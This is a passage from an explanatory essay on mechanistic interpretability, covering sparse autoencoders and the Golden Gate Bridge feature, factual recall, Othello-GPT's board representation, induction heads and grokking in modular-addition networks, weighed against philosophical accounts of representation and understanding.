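A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate the overlapping features. Researchers train it in four steps:

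1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector x at one layer for each token.
2. The autoencoder's encoder turns x into a much longer list of strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, setting any negative ones to zero.
3. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction d and adds up the results (plus a constant vector) to get x̂, an approximation of x.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the following loss:

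$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|$$

The first part of the loss penalizes bad approximations. The second penalizes activity, which makes the autoencoder sparse, and λ sets the balance between the two. In the example above, 3 units of bridge and 4 of cooking would rebuild the vector (3, 4) with a total activity of 7, but 5 units of chess would rebuild it with a total of 5, so the penalty favors chess, the correct explanation.

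Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction most strongly and try to identify what those texts have in common. This gives them a candidate feature, but it does not show whether the language model uses that direction.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known candidate is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported it in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions, and found this direction in the largest one. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

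If it does, it should respond to the bridge however someone presents it. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every case, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. This is an impressive spot check, but the sentences all name the bridge, so they test translation more than indirect description. Templeton and colleagues also say they had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously.

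Later work has found other features that respond to a surprisingly wide range of inputs. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 experiment by Tarng and colleagues on a feature for eyes. It responds to the word for eyes in several languages, to the colon in the text face ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes.

The feature should also respond only to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations essentially all occurred on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the LessWrong forum, objects that most of the time the feature is active on text unrelated to the bridge, so its name gives a false sense of security.

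Both can be right, because many of a feature's activations may be weak. Some weak activations could be interference, like the 3 units of bridge in the text about chess. Templeton and colleagues report that setting the weakest activations to zero does not make the autoencoder's approximations much worse, so those may carry little information. Still, the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" accurately describes only the feature's strong activations.

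In the best-known result, setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum made Claude describe itself as the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had inferred what the feature meant from texts where it was active, and its effect in an unrelated conversation matched their interpretation.

Two features for computer code strengthen the causal case because their effects are more precise. One responds to errors in code, including the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same typo in an English sentence. When the researchers amplified it, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they forced it to a large negative value, the model responded to a faulty program with the output it would have produced without the fault. The other feature responds to functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. Amplifying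 it made the model report that a program multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3.

Switching a feature off is less artificial than amplifying it that much. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and then set the active features to zero one at a time. The two features that contributed most to the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

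### When a feature represents something

A feature that correlates with the bridge might still not represent it. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for representation. The internal state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to use that information. Using this information must enable robust behavior related to the thing, meaning behavior that would survive small changes in circumstances. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behavior.

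Williams discusses a different kind of evidence, in which a whole pattern of internal states matches a pattern in the world. For example, Abdou and colleagues found that language models tend to represent the words for similar colors in similar ways. Williams argues that such a match isn't enough for representation, because one can find structural matches almost anywhere. The model must also use the match in a way that explains its success at some task.

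Even a match that affects the model's output can be misleading. Colors that look alike may also have names that people use in similar sentences. If the pattern of word use explains the model's success, the match with the colors themselves is a by-product. This is a serious worry for models trained only on text. Bender and Koller compared such a model to an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus could send a sensible reply about coconuts without knowing what a coconut is.

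The worry is weaker for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, since it also responds to photographs. There is also some evidence that models trained separately on text and on images come to organize concepts in similar ways. Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the best explanation is that both kinds of data reflect the structure of the world. But a 2026 analysis by Gröger and colleagues found that the size of the networks had inflated the apparent similarity. After they corrected for this, only local similarity clearly remained, meaning that concepts that are neighbors in one model tend to be neighbors in the other. Kim accepts that a system can track a structure without grasping it, as a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

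Yetman and Williams disagree about how success bears on representation. Yetman thinks a state can represent something even if the system uses it badly, just as a map is still a map when someone holds it upside down and gets lost. On this view, steering is good evidence of representation because it shows that the feature drives behavior related to the bridge. On Williams's view, this evidence is incomplete, because claiming to be a bridge is a failure and we need to explain how the model answers correctly when nobody interferes. The addition feature comes closer to providing that explanation. When the model ran ordinary code that added numbers, this feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on its answer.

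Many philosophers also think it must be possible to misapply a concept. Someone who calls a fox a dog has applied the concept *dog* incorrectly, so there must be a standard beyond what she calls a dog. Beckmann and Queloz draw on an argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière that a model's internal states can have such a standard. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts were selected for doing so. Training also selects internal states for their effects, so a state can acquire the function of representing the bridge. It would then be an error for that state to activate for something else.

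This shows how error is possible, but it doesn't say which activations are errors. When the feature responds weakly to Alcatraz, it might be misrepresenting Alcatraz as the bridge. Or training might have favored the weak response because texts about one San Francisco landmark often go on to mention another, in which case there is no mistake. The steered conversation doesn't help to decide, since the researchers forced the feature on. (Yetman leaves error out of his conditions altogether. He notes that a map with the right highways and the wrong side streets can still get a driver across the city.)

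### Whether autoencoders find the model's own features

The list of features depends on the size of the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues' smallest one had a single feature for San Francisco, which became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude could name them all. A general feature can also fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "short" because that word has its own feature.

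Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give reasons to doubt that any one size of autoencoder is the right one. They moved directions from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some directions improved the approximation, which means the smaller autoencoder had missed something. Others duplicated what was already there, and some of these looked like mixtures of several simpler directions.

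The sparsity penalty helps explain the mixtures. With three colors and three shapes, an autoencoder can describe every combination using six directions, but a blue square activates two. With nine directions, one for each combination, it activates only one, which the penalty favors. Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It broke "Einstein" down into parts such as science, fame and Germany. They studied only two fairly small models, but their results suggest that neither a small nor a large autoencoder gives a complete list of basic concepts.

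A more basic problem is that some candidate features look meaningful even when the language model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random parameters. They had another model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. The scores were often similar for trained and random models.

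Even a random network gives each token a consistent starting vector, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature for the word "bridge". Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact but forced the autoencoder's directions to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted autoencoder did about as well as a normal one on readability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's factual statements (0.73 against 0.72). In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features, while accounting for 71% of the variance.

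Directions kept "close to random" could still learn more than that phrase might suggest, because each could turn by about 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Turning it by 37 degrees can raise the cosine to about 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method itself.

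Most of these objections don't weaken the case for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because it doesn't depend on an average readability score. The Chinese and Greek names of the bridge share no characters, and we would not expect a network with random parameters to connect them with each other or with a photograph. Steering is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2024, because nearly random directions can also support successful edits, but it still adds some support when the same direction passes the other tests.

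Claims about whole inventories of features are less well supported. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* said researchers had found "millions of concepts" in the model. The autoencoders did produce millions of directions, but if San Francisco can be one feature or eleven, the number of directions is weak evidence of how many concepts the model has.

Conceptual understanding also doesn't require a separate direction for each concept. Templeton and colleagues note that a model could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. No single direction would then stand for the city, but every description of it could still lead to the same combination.

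## Facts and changing situations: stored associations and tracked states

In the second of Beckmann and Queloz's tiers, state-of-the-world understanding, a model links concepts into facts and tracks situations as they change. A model without this understanding might recognize the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions but have no information about where it is. A model can store the bridge's location during training because it stays the same, but it has to work out the position in a board game as it reads, since every move changes it.

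### How an MLP layer can store a fact

Leaving out some details, an MLP adds the following vector to a token's residual stream:

$$m = W_{\text{out}} \, \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\, x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are tables of learned weights, and $b$ is a list of constants. The first projection, $W_{\text{in}}\, x + b$, gives one number for each neuron. ReLU is a threshold that replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the second projection.

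Beckmann and Queloz explain fact storage with an idealized neuron that responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge. If the neuron adds the strengths of the features "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" and subtracts 4, its activation is 2 when both features have strength 3. In a text about the Brooklyn Bridge, only "Bridge" is active, so the result is −1, which the threshold turns into zero. The second projection has a weight from this neuron to each associated property, perhaps 0.9 for "in San Francisco", 1.0 for "completed in 1937" and 0.8 for "designed by Joseph Strauss". An activation of 2 therefore adds 1.8, 2.0 and 1.6 to those features. A negative weight to "Los Angeles" would help the model avoid placing the bridge there.

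Features in real models rarely correspond to single neurons, but the same arithmetic works for directions. Recall could also depend on conditions. The bridge wasn't in San Francisco in 1900, so a feature for that year might suppress the usual association, although Beckmann and Queloz know of no test of this.

This is still a form of memorization. The model has to learn each association separately, since nobody could derive the bridge's architect from its location. But unlike Blockhead, which needs an exact string of words, the MLP responds to a concept, so any description that activates the bridge feature also retrieves the facts. Each weight works in only one direction, so the model needs one weight to get from the bridge to San Francisco and another to get from San Francisco to the bridge.

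### Where models recall facts

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied where this happens in two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which it completed with "Apple". The model predicts "Apple" from the stream of the last token, "by", so information about Beats Music has to reach that stream through attention.

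The researchers blocked the last token's attention to the subject, a few layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation ("is owned by") first and the information about the subject afterward.

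By then, the subject's own stream contains much more information about it than its name. Geva and colleagues took the vector at the subject's last token, found the 50 vocabulary tokens that matched it best, and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. That share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the matches included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The researchers then zeroed out the contributions of attention or the MLPs, ten layers at a time, and found that early MLPs were the main source of these associations.

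In the last step, attention heads in the upper layers extract the requested property from the subject's stream. Geva and colleagues saw this in about 70% of predictions. Besides moving information, the heads often link subjects to properties in their own weights, so even in these models MLPs aren't the only place where facts are stored.

The Wikipedia measure counts related words, which aren't always facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's best matches included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". At this stage the stream contains loose associations, some of them wrong, and the model still has to select the one that answers the question.

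Other model families may use different components. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, added noise to the subject's vector, then restored one component at a time and measured how far the right answer recovered. Restoring early MLPs had a large effect in GPT-2 and LLaMA, whereas the large effect in Qwen and a DeepSeek model built on it came from restoring early attention layers.

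In a second test, cutting those attention layers out of the restored computation hardly reduced the recovery, which seemed to contradict this result. Choe and colleagues concluded that this test hadn't suppressed attention enough. They then zeroed out whole stretches of layers, and the results again pointed to attention in the Qwen-based models. So it is safer to say that models add facts at the subject's last token than to say that they always use MLPs to do it. Beckmann and Queloz's tier only requires the model to link the concepts, which either attention or MLPs can do.

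### Tracking a game of Othello

Learned weights can't store the current position in a game that the model has never seen. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) examined this problem with Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc was a separate token, and nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbors.

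Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color.

This makes the board hard to recover from a list of moves. If letters label the rows and numbers label the columns, the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 lies between two black ones and turns black. If white replies with C6, the same disc lies on a diagonal between two white ones and turns white again. The disc on D5 has changed color twice, but the list contains only "C5, C6".

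Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorized games, they trained another version after removing every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games. This version's error rate on the ordinary test games was 0.02%. It had never seen a sequence of moves starting with C5, although some positions that follow C5 can also arise from other openings.

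Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations, because good predictions don't show how the network makes them. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%. On an untrained network, nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time, so the low error on the trained network couldn't come simply from the probes working out the board on their own.

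The earlier linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property, whether each disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labeled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes could then identify the state of a square with up to 99.6% accuracy.

Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let a disc count as +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let the turn count as +1 for black and −1 for white. Multiplying the two gives the disc's color, again +1 for black and −1 for white. A nonlinear probe can do this multiplication, but a linear probe can't, because it can only add weighted numbers. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe may therefore have been doing a small part of the calculation itself.

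Beckmann and Queloz use the linear result to answer a skeptical comparison with climate models. A classifier might detect a jet stream in a climate model's numbers even though no variable in the model stands for one, and few people would say that the model understands jet streams. Othello-GPT has a separate, simple direction for each state of each square, so it represents the board much more explicitly. Othello-GPT's main achievement is tracking whose disc is on each square, because it is easy to compute which squares are empty. A square outside the center is empty until its name appears in the list of moves, and Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention layer.

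### Editing the board

Both teams also changed the network's internal representation of the board. Beckmann and Queloz explain why this matters with an analogy from Li, in which a crow that has listened to many games through a window begins to call out legal moves. Someone finds two kinds of seeds on its perch, laid out like the discs in the current game, and rearranges them. The crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

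Li and colleagues did the equivalent by adjusting the activations until the probe's output changed to a different state for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions against the same board.

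Another 1,000 edits produced boards that can't occur in any legal game, and the average error was even lower, at 0.06. This is the strongest evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, because it can't have memorized which moves usually follow a position that no game can reach.

Nanda and colleagues made similar edits by adding a vector. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they pushed the activations in the "mine" direction for that square, which gave 0.10 errors per position. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, with only 0.02 errors.

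A weaker argument is based on the shape of the board. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the probes' directions in two dimensions, neighboring squares appeared next to one another in a rough grid. They haven't shown that the network uses this arrangement, and Li and colleagues had found a jumbled grid even in an untrained network.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. They also found that one model's internal vectors could be mapped closely onto another's, which suggests that different models had learned similar features of the board.

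All these models were trained on Othello, so the results don't show that an ordinary chatbot tracks a game. Earlier training on ordinary language often made performance worse. The models were also much less reliable when they produced two moves at a time, with error rates of 2.8–6.2%. If the single-move error rate of below 0.1% applied independently to each move, fewer than 0.2% of the pairs would contain a mistake. Predicting one legal move is evidently easier than continuing the game.

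### A collection of local rules

The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT uses a board, but not how it computes one. The network can't update the board after each move as a person would, because it has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. The finished board for move 29 is available only in the later layers, so the early layers can't use it at move 30. The network has to recompute much of the board from the list of moves each time.

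OthelloGPT seems to do much of this with rules that apply only to particular squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that Lin and colleagues had found earlier. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 contain discs, this neuron pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs".

That is a reasonable guess, because a disc placed at the top of a column often traps the discs below it. But the move at A4 might have been legal because of a diagonal, leaving the column unchanged. The rule is a heuristic, and other parts of the network have to correct its mistakes. It also covers only these squares, although the same reasoning holds for A5, B5 and C5.

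Later layers contain neurons that detect patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own. The board has roughly 1,000 such patterns. Some neurons mostly track how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corners, for example, can't be legal in the first few moves but often are later.

Singh and colleagues measured how much of the network works by rules of this kind. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activity. Trees with at most four questions in a row accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer. When they replaced those neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still played legal moves very reliably, whereas removing the neurons caused a sharp drop in performance.

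They also tested individual patterns. Suppose a certain diagonal makes H3 legal. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched that diagonal, both in positions where it made H3 legal and in positions where H3 was legal for another reason. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move's probability fell to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with the matching pattern, compared with 0.76% of the others. The neurons do roughly what their rules describe. But in about two-thirds of the positions with the matching pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other mechanisms must also have supported it.

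Some of those mechanisms may be more general. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes that attention layers copy the color of each square from earlier moves, although it calls this a rough approximation. It also tests and rejects a theory of how the MLPs compute which discs change color. Researchers can therefore explain many of the network's individual neurons, but they can't yet fully explain how it keeps track of the board.

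### What changes near the end of a game

The board also seems to matter less late in the game. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first contained the correct board and which first contained the correct list of legal moves. From about move 30, the list of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the board. The probes also became less accurate near the end of the game.

A shortcut could explain this. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network can often make good predictions without tracking every disc. Beckmann and Queloz describe the network as switching from a model of the board to heuristics that need less computation.

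"Switching" is probably too strong a word, because the network still adjusted its moves when Nanda and colleagues edited the board in late positions. It averaged 0.112 errors per position, compared with 1.988 without the edit, which is almost as good as their result for the whole game. The shortcut apparently supplies an early answer while the board continues to influence the final one. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits contribute, or that later layers use the board to refine the early answer.

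### Whether local rules can make a world model

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a "world model", partly because they use the term differently. Chen and colleagues cite Yildirim and Paul, who define world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of things and processes in the real world. That definition doesn't require the system to compute the representation elegantly.

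By that definition, there is a good case that Othello-GPT has a model of the board. The local rules contribute to a common set of directions, and later neurons read from those directions to find legal moves. If a researcher changes one disc, all the moves that depend on it change too. Separate rules that led straight from move sequences to predictions wouldn't behave like this, especially on impossible boards.

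The case that Othello-GPT has a world model is much weaker if such a model has to include the rules of the game. Someone who understands trapping can apply the idea to any line on the board, while a neuron that handles one column has to be duplicated for the next. The known parts of Othello-GPT contain many special cases of this principle but no general version of it. Its use of a tracked board state is evidence of state-of-the-world understanding, but not of principled understanding.

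Compression gives a similarly mixed result. The network has about 25 million parameters, which take up 800 million bits at 32 bits each. Listing the moves of its 20 million training games would take about 7 billion bits, so the network can't just be storing the list. However, a program much smaller than the network could compute legal moves perfectly. The network captures much of the structure of Othello, but it uses far more bits than the shortest description would need.

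This fits well with Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding, in which deep learning systems often capture real regularities with many locally reliable fragments instead of a few reusable principles. The success of the board edits is evidence that such a system understands something, but it gets its results differently from a person who has grasped the rules.

The network can still be reliable on ordinary games despite this fragmentation. When it is trained on random games, its rules together cover almost every case that comes up, and its top move is illegal about once in 10,000 predictions. But a rule may be missing or wrong for a situation that was rare in training, even if the rules for similar situations work.

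### When good predictions imply an impossible world

Othello is an unusually favorable case because it has only 64 squares with three possible states each, and the list of moves contains all the information needed to reconstruct the board. Taxi routes are messier because the training data cover only the trips that people took, and many possible trips might never appear.

Chen and colleagues contrast the taxi system, whose accurate predictions implied impossible streets, with Othello-GPT, whose internal board provides evidence of model-based understanding. But the two results come from different kinds of test. The Othello researchers used probes to look for a board inside the network, while the taxi researchers combined many sequences of predictions and asked what street map could have produced them.

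A probe might find the taxi's correct position at every step even if the system makes inconsistent predictions about which streets connect. A system could also produce a consistent map without storing it in a form that a simple probe could read. The taxi result is therefore strong evidence against an accurate, usable map, but it doesn't rule out internal representations of some streets or locations.

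A system with a bad map can still make good predictions. Suppose it treats two streets as connected when a river separates them. If the usual routes never depend on that connection, the mistake barely affects its score on an ordinary test. But it could cause serious errors when a road closure forces the taxi to take another route.

The Othello experiments give some reason to think that training data matters here. Li and colleagues also trained a version of their network on games between expert players. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. Expert games cover a narrower range of positions, which might make an accurate representation of the board less necessary. But there were also far fewer of them, about 140,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety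 from that of quantity.

Small error rates also add up when a task has many steps. If errors were independent, the network trained on expert games would have about a 96% chance of making at least one illegal prediction over 60 moves, compared with about 0.6% for the one trained on random games. An incomplete model of the world may be adequate for suggesting the next turn on a familiar route, but planning a whole journey around a closed bridge also requires an accurate model of how the streets connect.

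## Principles: general procedures in place of memorized cases

Othello-GPT uses many local rules to track the board, while a person who grasps the principle of trapping needs only that one rule. Beckmann and Queloz look for evidence of principled understanding, their top tier, in circuits that carry out a general procedure.

### The induction head

The induction head is the circuit that completes "Michael" with "Jordan" in a text that has already mentioned Michael Jordan. A model that relied only on word frequencies might choose "Jackson" instead. Beckmann and Queloz describe two steps, which take place in different layers:

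1. At the first "Jordan", an attention head in an early layer attends to the previous token. It adds information to the stream of "Jordan" that marks it as the token after "Michael".
2. When "Michael" appears again, a head in a later layer computes a query that matches tokens marked as coming after "Michael". It finds "Jordan" and copies it into the current stream, which raises the logit of "Jordan".

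The early step is necessary because the initial vector for "Jordan" contains nothing about the word before it. Elhage and colleagues first found the circuit in a two-layer toy model. Most of the evidence for it in large models is behavioral. Some induction heads seem to match more loosely, for example in translation, where the earlier sequence is in another language.

Although the circuit works for any sequence, Beckmann and Queloz place it below principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts. If a text states that Paris is in Italy and later begins another sentence with "Paris is in", the induction head will favor "Italy", just as it would have favored "France" if the text had been correct. It captures the tendency of sequences to recur within a text, which is arguably a principle about language but not about cities or countries.

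### Grokking

The small network that adds modulo 113 is a much better candidate. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Each input was two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

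The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, after Robert Heinlein's invented word for a deep kind of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz mention that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

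The jump depends on weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero throughout training. A weight stays large only if it reduces the network's errors enough to offset this pull. When Nanda and colleagues used less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without any form of regularization it didn't happen. When they used enough training pairs, the delay disappeared, and the errors on training and test pairs fell together.

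### How the network adds 55 and 71

Nanda and colleagues found that the network gets 13 from 55 and 71 by treating numbers as angles, much as people do when they add hours on a clock.

The network places the 113 numbers around a circle. One step is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2. The two angles add up to 401.4 degrees. A full turn is 360 degrees, so this is the same position as 41.4 degrees, which is where 13 is. The network doesn't have to divide by 113, because going around the circle removes the extra 113.

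Inside the network, each angle takes the form of a cosine and a sine. On Nanda and colleagues' account, the attention and MLP layers combine them using the standard formulas for adding angles:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

For 55, the cosine is −0.997 and the sine is 0.083. For 71, they are −0.692 and −0.722. For the sum, the formulas give a cosine of 0.750 and a sine of 0.662, which are the values for 41.4 degrees.

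The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The number k is the frequency, which is 1 on the circle just described. If k is 2, each number is at twice its original angle, so the numbers go around the circle twice. The correct answer always scores exactly 1, because it makes a + b − c zero or a multiple of 113.

With only k = 1, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998 because the cosine is very flat near its peak. At k = 2, 12 scores slightly lower, but 69 scores 0.998 because doubling the angles moves it next to 13. At k = 1, 69 was on the opposite side of the circle and scored about −1, so adding the two scores eliminates it, but 12 still scores almost as high as 13.

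The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The last column below is the sum of the scores at these frequencies, weighted equally for simplicity.

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 1 and 2 together | The network's five frequencies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 1.99 | −1.97 |
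| 69 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 29 | 0.630 | −0.207 | 0.42 | 2.59 |

The higher frequencies easily separate 12 from 13. At k = 52, for example, one step is 166 degrees, so the two numbers are almost opposite each other. The strongest wrong answers are now 29 and 110, which both score 2.59.

In principle, any one of these frequencies could give the right answer. Since 113 is prime, each frequency assigns the same 113 scores to the possible answers, only in a different order. The correct answer scores 1, and the two answers next to it in that order score 0.998. Noise from other parts of the network could easily erase such a small lead. Because the correct answer has different neighbors at each frequency, combining five frequencies increases its lead from less than 0.002 to 2.41.

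### Separating the circuit from the memorized answers

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values did not change the network's accuracy. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the final scores, the network's error rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, its error, which was already tiny, fell by 70%.

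They then applied two of these ablations throughout training. They kept only the five frequencies to measure how well the circuit worked alone, and removed only those frequencies to measure how well the network could answer the training pairs without the circuit. They reasoned that without the circuit, the network was answering mostly from memory.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Error with only the five frequencies | Error on training pairs without them | Error on test pairs |
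|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network's answers barely change. It still gets the training pairs right and most of the others wrong. But it relies less and less on memory for the training pairs, and by the end of this phase the circuit is largely in place.

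The test score improves only during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorized answers. Until then, the memorized answers presumably add noise to the scores for unfamiliar pairs. So for thousands of passes, two mechanisms of very different quality both contribute to the network's answers. Removing the worse one may not explain the whole jump in the test score, though, because the circuit is still improving during cleanup.

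These measurements couldn't have predicted the jump, since the researchers had to know which five frequencies the finished network used. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, researchers usually analyze the finished mechanism first and then look for it in earlier versions of the network.

The review also describes Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, in which the memorized answers and the general circuit compete under weight decay. Memorizing each additional pair requires more weight, but the circuit requires the same weight for any number of pairs, so with enough data weight decay favors the circuit. This explanation predicts that a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if researchers continue training it on far fewer pairs, and that an intermediate amount of data can produce a late but only partial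 improvement. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions.

If this is right, training favors whichever mechanism achieves low error with smaller weights, whether or not that mechanism is a principle. For a small enough set of facts, it is memorization. This fits the idea of understanding as compression, since a rule compresses a list of facts only if it is shorter than the list.

### Freeborn's replication

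Freeborn reproduced the jump with a somewhat different network, which had two layers and no equals sign in its input. Although he trained it on 60% of the pairs, its test accuracy stayed low for a long time before rising to nearly 100%. The curve also spiked sharply around 22,000 and 42,000 training steps, which he connects with a known training instability called the slingshot mechanism.

Freeborn then broke the network's scores down into waves of different frequencies. A memorized table should spread across many frequencies, but the scores were concentrated in a small subset. He takes this as strong evidence that the network had a model of modular addition.

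The result confirms that the network found the right regularity, but it is weaker evidence about the circuit the network uses. If the scores depend only on a + b, much of this concentration follows mathematically, however the network computes them. Freeborn acknowledges that he wasn't trying to reconstruct the circuit in detail.

He also stresses that the experiment gives no evidence that the network grasps arithmetic in general. The modulus is built into the network's angles, so it couldn't add modulo 114 without further training. A child who understands remainders could switch to a new modulus immediately.

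### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks seem to solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and described two circuits. One, the Clock, is the procedure above, which combines two angles by multiplying their sines and cosines. Attention can perform this multiplication, but when the researchers replaced attention with a fixed operation that treated all tokens equally, the network still learned the task perfectly.

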